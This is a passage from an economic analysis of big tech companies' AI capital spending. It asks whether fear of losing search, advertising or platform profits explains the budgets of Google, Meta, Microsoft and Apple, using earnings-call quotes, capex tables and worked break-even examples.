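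The slowdown in search was small compared with the fall in market value. If search revenue had grown by 17%, as it did in the previous quarter, it would have been about $2.8 billion higher. Even if that shortfall recurred every quarter, it would total about $11 billion a year, less than one-fortieth of the market value lost. Investors must have revised their expectations of future growth, future spending or both.

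The news about AI Mode also concerned what Google would earn if it kept its users. In the invented example, this is like lowering the value of leading from 85 to 70, which reduces the company's value but also reduces what it stands to lose. Adding the $482 billion to the two earlier losses would be a mistake, because the three don't all measure the same fear.

Investors can also misjudge the threat. Tom Davenport, a professor at Babson College who studies AI, told Marketplace that the October fall was an overreaction and that Google had usually found ways to make money from new products. Alphabet was still worth about $3.3 trillion afterwards, more than twice its value after the Bard error. Investors who sold in February 2023 because they expected Google to lose search had so far been wrong, or had underestimated how much Google would do to prevent it.

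### Pichai's reasons for spending

On Alphabet's earnings call of 23 July 2024, an analyst asked about the return on its AI investment. Pichai answered that for Google the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. He said Google could work through any excess infrastructure because it would last a long time and be useful across the company. Failing to invest enough to be at the front, he said, would have a much more significant downside.

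The first reason makes overbuilding cheaper, and the second makes underbuilding more expensive. Suppose that having too little capacity would cost Google 100 and having too much would cost 20. Google should build if the chance that it will need the capacity is more than one in six. If it can reuse enough of the surplus to halve the cost of overbuilding, that threshold falls to one in eleven. A company can therefore have good reason to build data centres that it probably won't need for their original purpose.

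Pichai's remark is consistent with defensive spending, and many people have treated it as an admission of that, but he didn't say what Google might lose by being late. It could lose the search profits it already had, or miss out on new businesses such as selling AI services to other companies. A start-up with no existing profits could also have argued that it needed to spend to avoid missing new businesses, though it couldn't have been as confident of finding another use for spare data centres.

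Pichai's later statements to investors put more weight on growth. In Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call*, he described AI as bringing about "an expansionary moment for Search." In *Q1 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), he said that people liked the AI features and were coming back to Search more. TechSpot reports that after the October 2026 results, he called the company's investment a "long-range planning process" when discussing its plans to spend still more.

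The emphasis may have changed because Google's position improved. It may also have changed because he was speaking to shareholders, who would usually rather hear about new revenue than about the cost of keeping what they have. Neither the 2024 remark nor the later ones show how much Google would have spent without a threat to search.

### Search kept growing, and Google caught up

Google's search revenue has kept growing, which is the main evidence against a large losing penalty. The table shows year-over-year growth. The first figure is from Slashdot's *Google Struggling to Make AI Mode Searches Pay* (2026), and Pichai gave the next three in *Q4 earnings call*, *Q1 2026 earnings call* and *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026).

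| Quarter | Growth in search revenue |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 14.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 17% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 19% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 17% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12% |

Search revenue growth sped up for two quarters after Google had shown AI answers to most of its users. This would be surprising if those answers were destroying the old search business, or if chatbots were quickly taking it away. Even with growth at 12% in the latest quarter, more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, revenue was almost $7 billion higher than a year earlier.

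No rival has won, so Google's rising revenue doesn't show that it had nothing to lose. If its AI features kept people from leaving, the loss they prevented wouldn't appear in its accounts, and the figures would look the same if the threat had been exaggerated from the beginning. We could tell these apart only by knowing how search would have fared if Google had stayed out of AI, and no comparable search company made that choice.

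By 2026, Google's models had also caught up with the leaders, matching those of OpenAI and Anthropic on many tasks. Pichai called the launch of Gemini 3 in late 2025 a major milestone, and in October 2026 he told investors that the Gemini app had a billion users.

Models of firms that keep spending when they are close to losing apply mainly to Google in 2023 and 2024. Its later position is closer to a level race. In the multi-stage models, a penalty for losing raises spending far more in a level race than when a firm is close to losing, so Google's spending could keep rising after it caught up even if its fear of losing search stayed the same.

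Google's search profits also gave it the means to spend. Davenport told Marketplace that Google was in a much better position than OpenAI or Anthropic because its large search revenue could help it survive if it had built too many data centres. With that much money, Google might have invested heavily in AI even if its search business had been safe.

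## What Meta, Microsoft and Apple stood to lose as platforms

Google could lose search profit if people took their questions elsewhere. In a platform loss, a company can keep all its users and still lose profit, because another firm's product comes between them and that firm sets the terms. Many people reach Facebook through an iPhone, so Apple decides what the app may do and what data it may collect about them. The owner of an AI assistant could gain similar power. If people asked an assistant to find them a sofa instead of noticing one on Instagram, the assistant's owner would decide which sellers they heard about and could charge for the referral.

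Losing a platform to an intermediary that takes a share of revenue can reduce profit more than losing the same share of users. Suppose a firm has revenue of 100 and costs of 60, of which 30 rise and fall with the number of users. If 10% of users leave, profit falls from 40 to 33. If all the users stay but an intermediary takes 10% of the revenue, profit falls to 30, because the firm still has to serve everyone.

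How much an intermediary can take depends on the firm's alternatives. Suppose a firm gets revenue of 30 a year through a rival's assistant, and would keep only 10 of it if it refused to deal with the rival. The rival can demand up to 20. If the firm had a second-rate assistant of its own that would let it keep 22, the rival could demand no more than 8. The firm's own assistant would therefore be worth up to 12 a year, even if the firm made a deal with the rival and hardly anyone used the firm's assistant. A decent second-best product reduces the loss here, unlike in the contests described earlier, where coming second was worth nothing.

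### What Apple's tracking change cost Meta

Meta has already lost money because it depends on Apple's platform. In 2021 Apple began letting iPhone users stop apps from tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. Meta had used the tracking data to choose which ads to show and to prove to advertisers that the ads led to sales. Meta estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022 alone (Wallace, 2026, *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple's terms*).

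That loss was more than 8% of Meta's 2021 revenue of $118 billion and, if costs stayed the same, about a fifth of its operating profit. A permanent annual loss of that size, discounted at 10% a year, would have a present value of $100 billion. Yet Apple had no social network, and Facebook's users had not left.

The $10 billion was Meta's own forecast, and the company had reason to overstate it. Meta had campaigned against the change and needed to explain slowing growth while TikTok competed for its users' attention. The loss also shrank because Meta rebuilt its advertising systems, relying heavily on AI to predict people's interests from less data. Some of Meta's AI investment was therefore defensive before ChatGPT existed, though even having the best chatbot would not have stopped Apple from changing the iPhone's rules.

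### Zuckerberg's reasons for spending

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, worried about depending on other companies' platforms long before the AI race. In a 2015 email to colleagues that later became public, he wrote that Facebook was vulnerable to Google and Apple because they controlled the main mobile platforms. He wanted to invest in virtual and augmented reality to have a stronger position on the next platform. Meta has since spent tens of billions of dollars on that technology but still depends on the iPhone.

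Zuckerberg applied the same reasoning to AI in his July 2024 essay "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". Meta was giving away its Llama models for anyone to download and modify. He argued that Meta needed reliable access to the best technology and should not depend on a competitor's closed system, whose owner could restrict what Meta built. Wallace notes that Zuckerberg called building under Apple's restrictions one of his formative experiences. Zuckerberg also pointed out that giving models away cost Meta little, since selling access to them was not its business.

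This is Zuckerberg's clearest case for spending on AI to protect against platform loss, but it doesn't require Meta to lead. If good models are freely available, whoever made them, no supplier can charge Meta much or cut it off. The argument supports keeping open models close to the frontier, which might cost far less than trying to overtake everyone.

Meta has since moved towards owning more of the technology itself. In October 2026 it launched Muse Wonder, which it calls its first frontier model, and it plans to sell other companies access to it. Zuckerberg told the podcast *Cheeky Pint* (2026, *Muse Wonder*) that Meta builds its own data centres and chips, but said this was less about owning a platform for its own sake than about "being able to build the best things". He also said that building its own models would help Meta run the company better and let it train them in the particular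 skills that personal assistants need. A firm with no existing business could also hope for both gains.

Mark Zuckerberg's best-known defence of Meta's AI spending dates from September 2025. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'* (Smith, 2025) quotes him as saying that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side". He argued that if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrived in three years and Meta had built for five, the company would be "out of position" on the technology he expected to create the most new products and value in history.

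We can roughly estimate how much Zuckerberg must have thought being late would cost Meta. Suppose there was a one in four chance that superintelligence would arrive early, and that Meta would waste $200 billion if it didn't. Building fast would then be worthwhile if being late would cost more than $600 billion, about a third of Meta's market value at the time. If Meta could recover half of the wasted investment by renting out the data centres, the threshold would fall to $300 billion.

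Meta was less able than Google to recover such costs. Wallace points out that it had no cloud business to rent out spare capacity through, although Zuckerberg confirmed plans for one in 2026. By his estimate, a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion to build and about $15 billion a year to run.

He spoke of new products and new value that Meta would miss if it were late, and nothing in his remark suggests that Meta would lose the advertising profits it already had. *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that in the same interview he acknowledged that Meta's survival did not depend on AI succeeding. He contrasted Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic, which had to keep raising money.

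The loss that Meta's executives discussed was the cost of a failed investment. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer, recalled that Susan Li, the chief financial officer, took him aside several times in late 2025 to warn him that the new model had to work. If it didn't, she said, the result would be "very, very bad in financial terms" (Witman, 2026, *A 44-minute call and a memo*). Meta could have avoided that loss by spending less, so the risk was a reason to stay out, like the damaged reputation in the first set of examples, but Meta went ahead anyway.

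Zuckerberg's longest statement, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, appeared in August 2026. It argues that superintelligence is safe only if many people have it, because they can then check one another's power. He writes that most other developers build AI for companies and governments, so Meta has to be among the leaders for individuals to benefit. He also writes that if only one business had superintelligence, it would outcompete all others. Those would presumably include Meta, but he presents this as a danger to the economy.

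The essay does not argue for protecting Meta's profits. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted more than 6,500 words without a mention of advertising, Facebook or Instagram. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a scathing critique, finds that the essay's policy proposals, such as building data centres faster and letting companies train models on the outputs of other companies' models, closely match Meta's commercial interests. A chief executive may leave a fear of losing profits out of a public essay, so its absence is weak evidence of what he believes.

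Zuckerberg writes in the essay that competitors copy AI innovations within months, but that even a two-month lead is extremely valuable because people want the most advanced model. Fast copying would reduce the penalty for falling behind, but a short delay could still do lasting damage if users rarely switched back after trying a better assistant.

### Meta's advertising and its hopes for Muse

Meta's advertising business showed no sign of losing its platform to AI in the third quarter of 2026. The table combines figures from *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (EconoTimes, 2026), *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026), *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) and *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (Eastmoney, 2026), a Chinese account of the earnings call. The change in capital spending is calculated from Gerut's figures.

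| Meta, third quarter of 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | +26% |
| Number of ads shown | +10% |
| Average price per ad | +14% |
| Daily users | +3% |
| Operating profit before the teen-safety settlement | +11% |
| Capital spending | +80% |

An intermediary taking over Meta's relationship with advertisers would probably push down Meta's ad prices. But in the United States and Canada, where AI assistants are widely used, those prices rose by 23%, according to *Meta's ad revenue gains 26%* (Rijo, 2026).

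Some of this growth came from AI. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results*, reports that Meta credits its AI improvements with producing more clicks and purchases. Eastmoney reports from the call that one change to Instagram's recommendations increased the time people spent watching its short videos by more than 4%, and a new system for finding posts on Facebook added 1%. But Li also attributed higher ad prices to a better economy than a year earlier, and Meta hasn't published an estimate of how much revenue it would have earned without AI.

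If AI makes ads more effective, Meta would want to buy a good deal of computing power even if no rival threatened it. This ordinary payoff from investing weakens the case that fear explains the budget, but it doesn't explain the whole budget either. Revenue rose by $13.4 billion from a year earlier, but operating profit before the settlement rose by only about $2.4 billion, as Meta spent more on infrastructure, outside AI services and legal costs.

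Much of the new revenue Meta hopes for depends on Muse, a personal assistant launched in the United States in September 2026 that can shop, book travel and manage a calendar. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up by late October, and about a quarter of them used it on a given day. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them make a sale. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the fee as a new source of revenue beyond advertising. Rijo notes that Meta hasn't set the fee or a date for introducing it.

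Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps, as Bell (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. That is a demanding target, because the average American user of the apps already brings in hundreds of dollars a year, according to Eastmoney. Orders through Muse average a little over $200. At a hypothetical fee of 3%, Meta would earn about $6 per order and need 50 orders a year to earn $300 from one person. Subscriptions would add to this, but Muse is expensive to run. Zuckerberg said Meta would use computing power ten times as efficiently within a year and might make large profits from Muse within several years.

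Muse would put Meta in the position it resented Apple for holding. Merchants who now buy ads on Instagram would pay Meta for access to a customer's assistant. If a rival's assistant became more popular, the rival would collect those fees, and Meta might lose the ads as well. Meta therefore has both something to gain and something to lose, and the two are hard to separate because they involve the same shoppers.

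Muse may also displace Meta's own advertising. Online shops were the largest source of Meta's ad growth in the quarter, according to *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026), and shopping is the most popular use of Muse. People who use an assistant to compare sofas have less need to see sofa ads. Meta would then face the same trade-off as Google with AI Mode.

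On balance, Meta describes a missed gain more than a feared loss. In 2024 it argued for protecting itself from closed platforms, but even then Zuckerberg complained mainly that Apple's rules kept Meta from building better products. Its 2025 argument was about new value that Meta might fail to capture. A start-up could have made the same argument, so these statements are weak evidence that a losing penalty drives Meta's spending. Apple's tracking change is better evidence that Meta has something to fear, because it shows that a platform owner can harm a business even when its users stay loyal.

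### How investors received the spending

Investors have often disliked Meta's spending plans even when its advertising was doing well. In October 2025 its shares slid after it reported strong results but warned of much higher expenses in 2026 (The Independent, *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026*, 2025). Witman writes that investors also reacted nervously as the forecast for 2026 capital spending rose towards $145 billion, about twice the 2025 total. In July 2026, Zuckerberg had not convinced everyone that faster growth showed the investment was paying off (Adams, *Meta touts industry-leading ad revenue growth, but AI unease rises*, 2026).

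A fall in the share price can mean that investors expect the extra spending to earn or protect less than it costs. It can also mean they have learned that staying competitive costs more than they had expected. In that case, spending could still be Meta's best choice, as it was for the incumbent with 140 to lose.

Meta's shares rose after the October 2026 results, with reported gains ranging from 2.9% to 7% depending on the time of evening. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) reports that capital spending was about $35 billion for the quarter, below the $41 billion investors had expected. Revenue was also higher than expected. Investors may therefore have been pleased by Muse, the advertising business or the lower capital spending.

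Meta's free cash flow fell from $784 million in the second quarter (Meta, 2026) to negative $2.1 billion in the third. The company had also made $454.5 billion in non-cancelable commitments, most of them for AI infrastructure, so stopping would be expensive even if the case for competing weakened.

Shareholders who disagree with Zuckerberg can sell their shares but can't outvote him. Meta warned in a filing that a proposed California wealth tax might force him to sell enough shares to reduce his voting power to about 53% or lower. At 53% he would still have a majority. His view of the risk of being late therefore matters more to Meta's budget than the market's view.

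### What Microsoft's executives wrote in 2019

The best direct evidence of a defensive motive is an email about OpenAI that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, sent to its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and co-founder Bill Gates on 12 June 2019. A redacted version became public in 2024 through the US government's search case against Google.

Scott wrote that he had at first dismissed the AI projects of OpenAI and Google's DeepMind as game-playing stunts, but became "very, very worried" when he looked into the gap between Google and Microsoft in training language models. Google had published the design of its BERT model, but Microsoft still needed about six months to reproduce it because its computing infrastructure wasn't good enough. Google had used that time to put BERT into products and move on to larger models. Scott mentioned better answers in Google Search and a Gmail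 autocomplete feature that he found scarily good. He thought Microsoft was several years behind its competitors in the scale of its machine learning.

Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, and told her it explained why he wanted "to do this". In July 2019 Microsoft announced it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

Scott's message is stronger evidence than any public statement by Pichai or Zuckerberg because he wrote it privately, before the decision, to the people who would make it, and Nadella adopted his reasoning. Scott might have overstated the danger to win support for the investment, but he described specific failures that his colleagues could check.

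The email shows that Microsoft feared falling behind Google, but the published parts contain no estimate of how much existing profit was at risk. Microsoft's stake differed between the two products Scott named. It had little to lose in search, where Bing was a distant second. It had far more at stake in email and office software, and in its cloud business, whose customers might move to Google if Google's AI tools were better.

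The investment was also small for Microsoft, which had earned $39 billion in the year to June 2019. Spending $1 billion would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a $100 billion loss by one percentage point. A modest fear was therefore enough to justify the first payment, and the email can't explain the far larger sums Microsoft has since spent on data centres.

Microsoft had invested in OpenAI as a defence, but by 2023 it was also using OpenAI's technology to try to take search profits from Google. When it launched the new Bing in February of that year, it told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue. Google's own defensive spending then rose.

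Investing in OpenAI reduced Microsoft's disadvantage against Google but made Microsoft dependent on a supplier that could sell to the same customers. Microsoft named OpenAI as a competitor in its 2024 annual report and has since developed more of its own models. Using OpenAI's technology had protected Microsoft's products, but the company could still lose its position as a platform.

### Apple's restraint

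Apple owns perhaps the most valuable platform, but it has not tried to match its rivals' spending. The iPhone brought in about half of Apple's $416 billion in revenue in the year to September 2025. Apple's capital spending that year was about $13 billion, compared with Meta's $72 billion in calendar 2025. Apple could have afforded more, since it spent around $90 billion buying back its shares. Capital spending somewhat understates Apple's effort in AI, because the company also rents computing power and pays for research.

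Apple's executives were aware of the threat. Eddy Cue testified that Safari searches had fallen and that people might not need an iPhone in ten years, "as crazy as it sounds". Apple's interest in the case may have coloured his testimony, but companies rarely volunteer in court that their main product may become obsolete.

In the race models, a firm with so much at stake might still hold back for several reasons. One is that the loss may be years away. At a discount rate of 10%, a loss that begins in ten years is worth only 39% of the same loss beginning today. Waiting also lets Apple see which devices and assistants people like before it commits.

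Apple's weakness in AI is another possible reason it held back. In March 2025 it postponed improvements to its assistant, Siri, that it had already advertised. From that position, the race may not have been worth entering, even if Apple had a lot to lose.

Apple may also have lost little so far from others' success. People need a device to use an assistant, and many use an iPhone. Muse itself became popular through Apple's App Store, where it was the most downloaded free app soon after launch. Apple usually takes a share of chatbot subscriptions bought through iPhone apps. In the last three months of 2025, with the better Siri still unavailable, iPhone revenue rose by about 23% to a record, so Apple's lag in AI evidently wasn't driving customers away.

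### Apple's agreement to use Google's models

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multiyear agreement for Apple to base its next generation of AI models on Google's Gemini. The models would power a more personal Siri and run on Apple's devices and private servers. The companies didn't announce a price, but Bloomberg had reported a few months earlier that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year, far less than the $20 billion Google paid Apple in 2022 to be Safari's default search engine.

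The terms let Apple buy the technology and keep its direct relationship with users, who still speak to Siri. Apple still decides which apps and services Siri can reach, and Google supplies a component, as a chipmaker might. If Apple had made Google's Gemini app the iPhone's main assistant, Google would have come between Apple and its customers, as Meta fears another company could do to it.

Google's Android competes with the iPhone, which gave Google a reason to refuse Apple a licence. But refusing would have gained Google little, because OpenAI or Anthropic could have supplied Apple instead, and Google also earns a great deal from searches on iPhones.

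Apple's agreement with Google has reduced the penalty for being behind in models, but how much depends on Apple's other options at renewal. Suppose Apple would make a profit of 95 with Google's model before paying Google, and 90 with the next-best supplier's model after paying that supplier. Google could then charge at most 5. If Google pulled ahead and the alternative would leave Apple with only 75, Google could charge up to 20. Apple would then lose profit to a higher fee, even if it kept every customer.

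Apple still has some protection against this because it could train its own model, which would only need to be good enough to improve its bargaining position. But the longer Apple saves money by relying on Google's models, the harder it may be to keep the researchers and experience it would need to train one, and that could weaken its position in later negotiations.

Licensing Google's models does less about the danger Cue described, which it can at most delay. A better Siri gives people a reason to keep their iPhones, but it can't make them want a phone if another device suits them better. Meta is about to sell Muse Charm, a small gadget for talking to its assistant without a smartphone, and is adding Muse to its glasses. OpenAI is developing hardware with Jony Ive, who designed the iPhone. If one of these products replaces the phone for everyday tasks, Apple will need a successful device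 of its own, which the licence won't provide.

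## How much of the spending the losing penalty explains

A company may spend heavily on AI to protect profits it already earns or to win new ones, and the two motives lead to different behaviour. If fear of losing drives the spending, companies with more profit exposed to AI should spend more, and their budgets should rise when the threat grows. They should keep spending even when the new revenue won't cover the cost, and spend less if they find a cheaper defence. These predictions don't follow for a company that has no existing profits to protect and spends only to win new ones.

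### Five companies' capital spending

The table gives capital spending in billions of dollars. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collected the first four companies' October guidance for 2026. Most of their earlier figures come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* or are calculated from its growth rates. Apple's fiscal years end in September, and its last figure is actual spending rather than guidance.

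| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Free cash flow, latest 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 | 20 |
| Meta | 32 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 | about 85 with Microsoft |
| Microsoft | 28 | 41 | 76 | 118 | 170 | about 85 with Meta |
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 135 | 220 | −42 |
| Apple | 11 | 11 | 9 | 13 | 9 | 136 |

The free cash flow figure for Alphabet is from Rijo (2026), *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, and the one for Amazon is from Chittum (2026), *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Fitzgerald puts the total for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $62.4 billion, 70% less than a year earlier. Subtracting Alphabet's and Amazon's figures leaves about $85 billion for Meta and Microsoft together. *Apple’s capital-light AI strategy propels free cash flow to $136.1 billion* (MacDailyNews,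 2026) reports that Apple had $136.1 billion, more than twice the other four companies' total.

The rows are only roughly comparable. The research group Epoch AI notes that Microsoft counts some leased equipment as capital spending while Alphabet counts only cash purchases, and that no company discloses how much of its total goes to AI. Amazon's figure includes warehouses. Meta's figure leaves out most of a $27 billion data centre project in Louisiana, because Meta owns only 20% of it and will rent the rest.

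Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that by April 2026, executives were complaining more about soaring component costs than about a shortage of capacity. Some of the increase in spending since 2025 therefore reflects higher prices rather than more computing power.

### Capacity built for cloud customers

Amazon separately reports capital spending for its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS accounted for $96.5 billion, or 72%, of Amazon's total in 2025, and for $51.1 billion, or 65%, of the $78.7 billion total in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet gives a rougher indication. Its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, told a conference in March 2026 that Google Cloud would get about half of the year's machine-learning computing power, or slightly more (Alphabet, 2026). Microsoft gives no comparable split between its cloud customers and its own products. Meta is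 only now planning a cloud business, so it has built almost everything for itself.

If Alphabet's spending divides the same way as its computing power, roughly $100 billion of its 2026 budget is for its own use. Adding about $140 billion from Meta gives $240 billion, a third of the four companies' combined guidance. That is about the most Google and Meta could be spending this year to protect search and social media profits. Microsoft and Amazon also use some of their capacity to defend their own products, but outsiders can't tell how much.

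A company with cloud customers waiting would build more data centres even if no rival threatened its other businesses. In the third quarter, Google Cloud's operating income rose by $7.5 billion from a year earlier, which is an increase of $30 billion a year at that rate. Its backlog of signed contracts grew from $240 billion at the end of 2025 to $567.7 billion in September. Microsoft's Azure cloud grew by 48%, and the company's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that "we still have demand that exceeds supply".

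Cloud spending can still be partly defensive. A customer that can't get capacity from AWS may move to Azure and take its ordinary computing business with it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers who spend more on AI also buy more of AWS's older services. Running short of AI chips could therefore cost Amazon profits it already earns.

Some of the demand also comes from the AI race itself. Anthropic, for example, agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's AI chips. A backlog built on such contracts depends on customers continuing to raise or earn enough money to pay. Rijo found that Alphabet has also given $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment, and may have to pay if the tenants don't.

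These sales are some evidence against the view that Google is spending mainly to protect search. If Google greatly feared losing users to another AI developer, it would hesitate to sell that developer computing power. However, Google may expect that Anthropic would get chips elsewhere if Google refused, and Google owns part of Anthropic. If Anthropic's assistant took users from Google's search engine, Google would recover some of the loss through cloud revenue and its shares in Anthropic. Selling to rivals therefore reduces Google's losing penalty, which gives it less reason to outspend them.

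### Spending compared with existing profit

Google has more existing profit to protect than Meta, and chatbots threaten it more directly, but Meta spends more on its own AI. Google Services, the division that includes search and YouTube, earned $39.2 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of about $157 billion. Alphabet's estimated $100 billion of AI spending for its own use is about 64 cents for every dollar of that profit. Meta earned about $23 billion in the quarter, excluding the cost of its legal settlement, an annual rate of about $92 billion. Its $140 billion of spending is about $1.50 per dollar of profit.

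The losing penalty explains Apple's spending even less well. Apple's iPhone revenue rose 21% to $254.1 billion in fiscal 2026, according to *Apple Q4 financials* (Evans, 2026). A device that replaced the phone would put most of that revenue at risk, yet Apple's capital spending fell.

This comparison uses total profit because nobody outside the companies knows how much of it a rival's AI could take. Even if every company were spending defensively, spending might track profit only loosely, because training a leading model costs about as much for a company defending $90 billion a year as for one defending $150 billion. In the lottery-style contest described earlier, a threatened firm also spends more when its technology is moderately weaker, which could describe Meta in 2025.

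In the same contest, though, two rivals spend in proportion to their stakes, so Meta's spending is easier to explain if it expects to gain a lot from products such as Muse. Zuckerberg gave the same reason when he defended the risk of overspending.

### Budgets before and after the threats

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was the clearest threat Google had faced in years, and its managers declared an internal "code red". But Alphabet's capital spending barely rose in 2023 and, according to Platformonomics, took more than a year to accelerate. Meta and Amazon cut theirs. Microsoft, the challenger in search, raised its spending first, by 45%. It already had access to OpenAI's technology and hoped to take search revenue from Google.

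Data centres take a long time to plan and build, so the delay doesn't prove that Google was unworried. It could respond faster in other ways, and in April 2023 it merged its two main AI laboratories. Meta was also recovering from a poor 2022 and cutting costs across the company. Annual capital spending changes too slowly to show what executives feared in the first few months.

Later budgets are more informative because Alphabet more than doubled its planned spending while the apparent threat to search was receding. At the March 2026 conference, the Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak recalled that a year earlier, investors had been discussing whether AI would disrupt search. Alphabet's market value had since grown from about $2 trillion to almost $4 trillion. Its planned spending grew even faster, from about $75 billion for 2025 to between $175 billion and $185 billion for 2026.

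Alphabet raised the range twice more in 2026, in April and July. Search revenue was growing by 17% to 19% at the time, and the cloud backlog had nearly doubled in the first quarter. When search growth slowed to 12% in October, Alphabet left its 2026 range unchanged. It repeated that spending would rise significantly in 2027, as it had told investors in a June presentation for its share sale (Alphabet (2026)). One quarter is too short to judge how Alphabet is responding to the slowdown. So far, the increases have followed demand more closely than bad news about search.

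As noted earlier, a losing penalty can also raise a laggard's spending after it has caught up, as Google did over the same period. But if higher spending counts as evidence of fear whether the threat grows or recedes, Alphabet's budgets can't be used to test whether fear drives spending. Testing that would require measuring how far each company was from the leader and predicting its spending from that distance before seeing its budget.

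### Poor returns, or returns that haven't arrived

Negative free cash flow doesn't by itself show that companies are accepting poor returns. A company pays for a data centre before anyone uses it, so even a very profitable expansion can consume cash for several years.

A rough calculation suggests that Google's spending on its own AI has earned little directly so far. Ashkenazi said that about 65% of the third quarter's spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest went to data centres, which last seven to 40 years. If the data centres last 20 years on average, $100 billion of new capacity loses about $12.6 billion of its value each year. Electricity and a return for investors add to that annual cost.

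Search revenue in the third quarter was about $6.8 billion higher than a year earlier. At Google Services' average margin of 41%, this added $2.8 billion of profit, or about $11 billion over a year. That growth, whatever caused it, would not quite cover the depreciation on the equipment bought in one year.

The comparison is harsh on Google, because the same capacity serves YouTube, the Gemini app and research, and some of the revenue may come later. But we would expect this result if much of the investment went to preserving revenue instead of adding to it. We would also expect it if Google were an optimistic company in the early years of a successful investment. Only later results, or Google's own forecasts, could distinguish between the two explanations.

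Ashkenazi told the conference that Alphabet estimates what it will get from each investment, whether for search, cloud or its Waymo robotaxis, and then tracks the results. She didn't say what baseline it compares them with. Suppose a project keeps annual search profit at 100 when it would otherwise fall to 80. The project earns 20 a year compared with what would have happened without it, but a comparison with the previous year would show no gain. A company can therefore approve defensive investment through an ordinary profitability test, as long as the test counts avoided losses.

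Amazon justifies its spending mostly by the growth it expects. Jassy called current demand "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and said AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Investors weren't reassured, and Amazon's shares fell about 7% after its results. As with Meta, investors' doubts aren't evidence of a defensive motive, because a company can also overspend in pursuit of growth.

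### Apple's cheaper defence and Meta's refusal of one

Apple's agreement to use Google's models somewhat supports the prediction that companies spend less when a cheaper defence is available. In the fiscal year of the deal, Apple (2026) reported record revenue of $479 billion, and its capital spending fell by nearly $4 billion.

Apple's licensing agreement can't explain the whole difference in spending between Apple and its rivals, because Apple was already spending little before the companies announced the agreement in January 2026. Calcbench's *CapEx* (2026) found that Apple spent less in the last three months of 2025 than a year earlier. Apple may have already expected several suppliers to compete to sell it a model. But licensing isn't evidence of a defensive motive, because a company that only wanted new revenue from AI would also prefer to license if it doubted its own researchers.

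Meta could also have defended itself cheaply by using freely available models and supporting their development. It nevertheless increased its capital spending by 84% in 2025 and expects to roughly double it in 2026, so it evidently wanted more than protection against a supplier.

The penalty account can explain both companies' behavior after the fact. Apple's loss may be years away, and Meta may fear that a rival's assistant will come between it and its users, which a downloaded model wouldn't prevent. But because the account fits both Google's escalation and Apple's restraint, it is useful only if it predicts which threatened companies will spend. One possible predictor is whether the AI developer still needs something the incumbent sells. Chatbot companies have reason to deal with Apple because they need phones to reach people, but they have much less need for Google's search results pages.

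### Newcomers with little to protect

xAI had no customers when Elon Musk founded it in 2023. The following year it built a data centre in Memphis with about 100,000 Nvidia chips, which it then expanded. OpenAI and Anthropic also committed to computing costs far above their revenue. None of the three companies began with a profitable business that a rival's AI could destroy.

The newcomers show that the hope of new profits can support very large spending. Google and Meta could hope for the same profits, and they also had their own cash and existing users. They would therefore have made some of their investment even if their old businesses had been safe.

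Newcomers are an imperfect stand-in for incumbents that face no losing penalty. They spend investors' money, and a firm that won't have to repay its backers if it fails may spend more than its stake would justify. Founders may want influence or scientific success as well as profit. And once a newcomer succeeds, it soon has something to lose. OpenAI began with no subscribers, but it could now lose many to a better rival product.

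### A break-even sum for Google search

Google's search revenue was $63.35 billion in the third quarter. At that rate and an assumed margin of 35%, search would produce about $89 billion of profit a year. It would be worth $1.33 trillion at 15 times annual profit, a rough valuation for a stable business. If Alphabet spent $200 billion in one year purely to protect search, it would break even if the spending cut the chance of losing the whole business by 15 percentage points.

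The next table changes the assumptions. The dollar amounts are in billions.

| Change from the basic case | Value at risk | Spending | Necessary cut in the chance of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,330 | 200 | 15 points |
| Margin of 41% | 1,560 | 200 | 13 points |
| Margin of 25% | 950 | 200 | 21 points |
| Ten years' profit instead of 15 | 890 | 200 | 23 points |
| Half of search profit at risk | 670 | 200 | 30 points |
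| A tenth of search profit at risk | 130 | 200 | Not possible |
| Three years of spending | 1,330 | 600 | 45 points |
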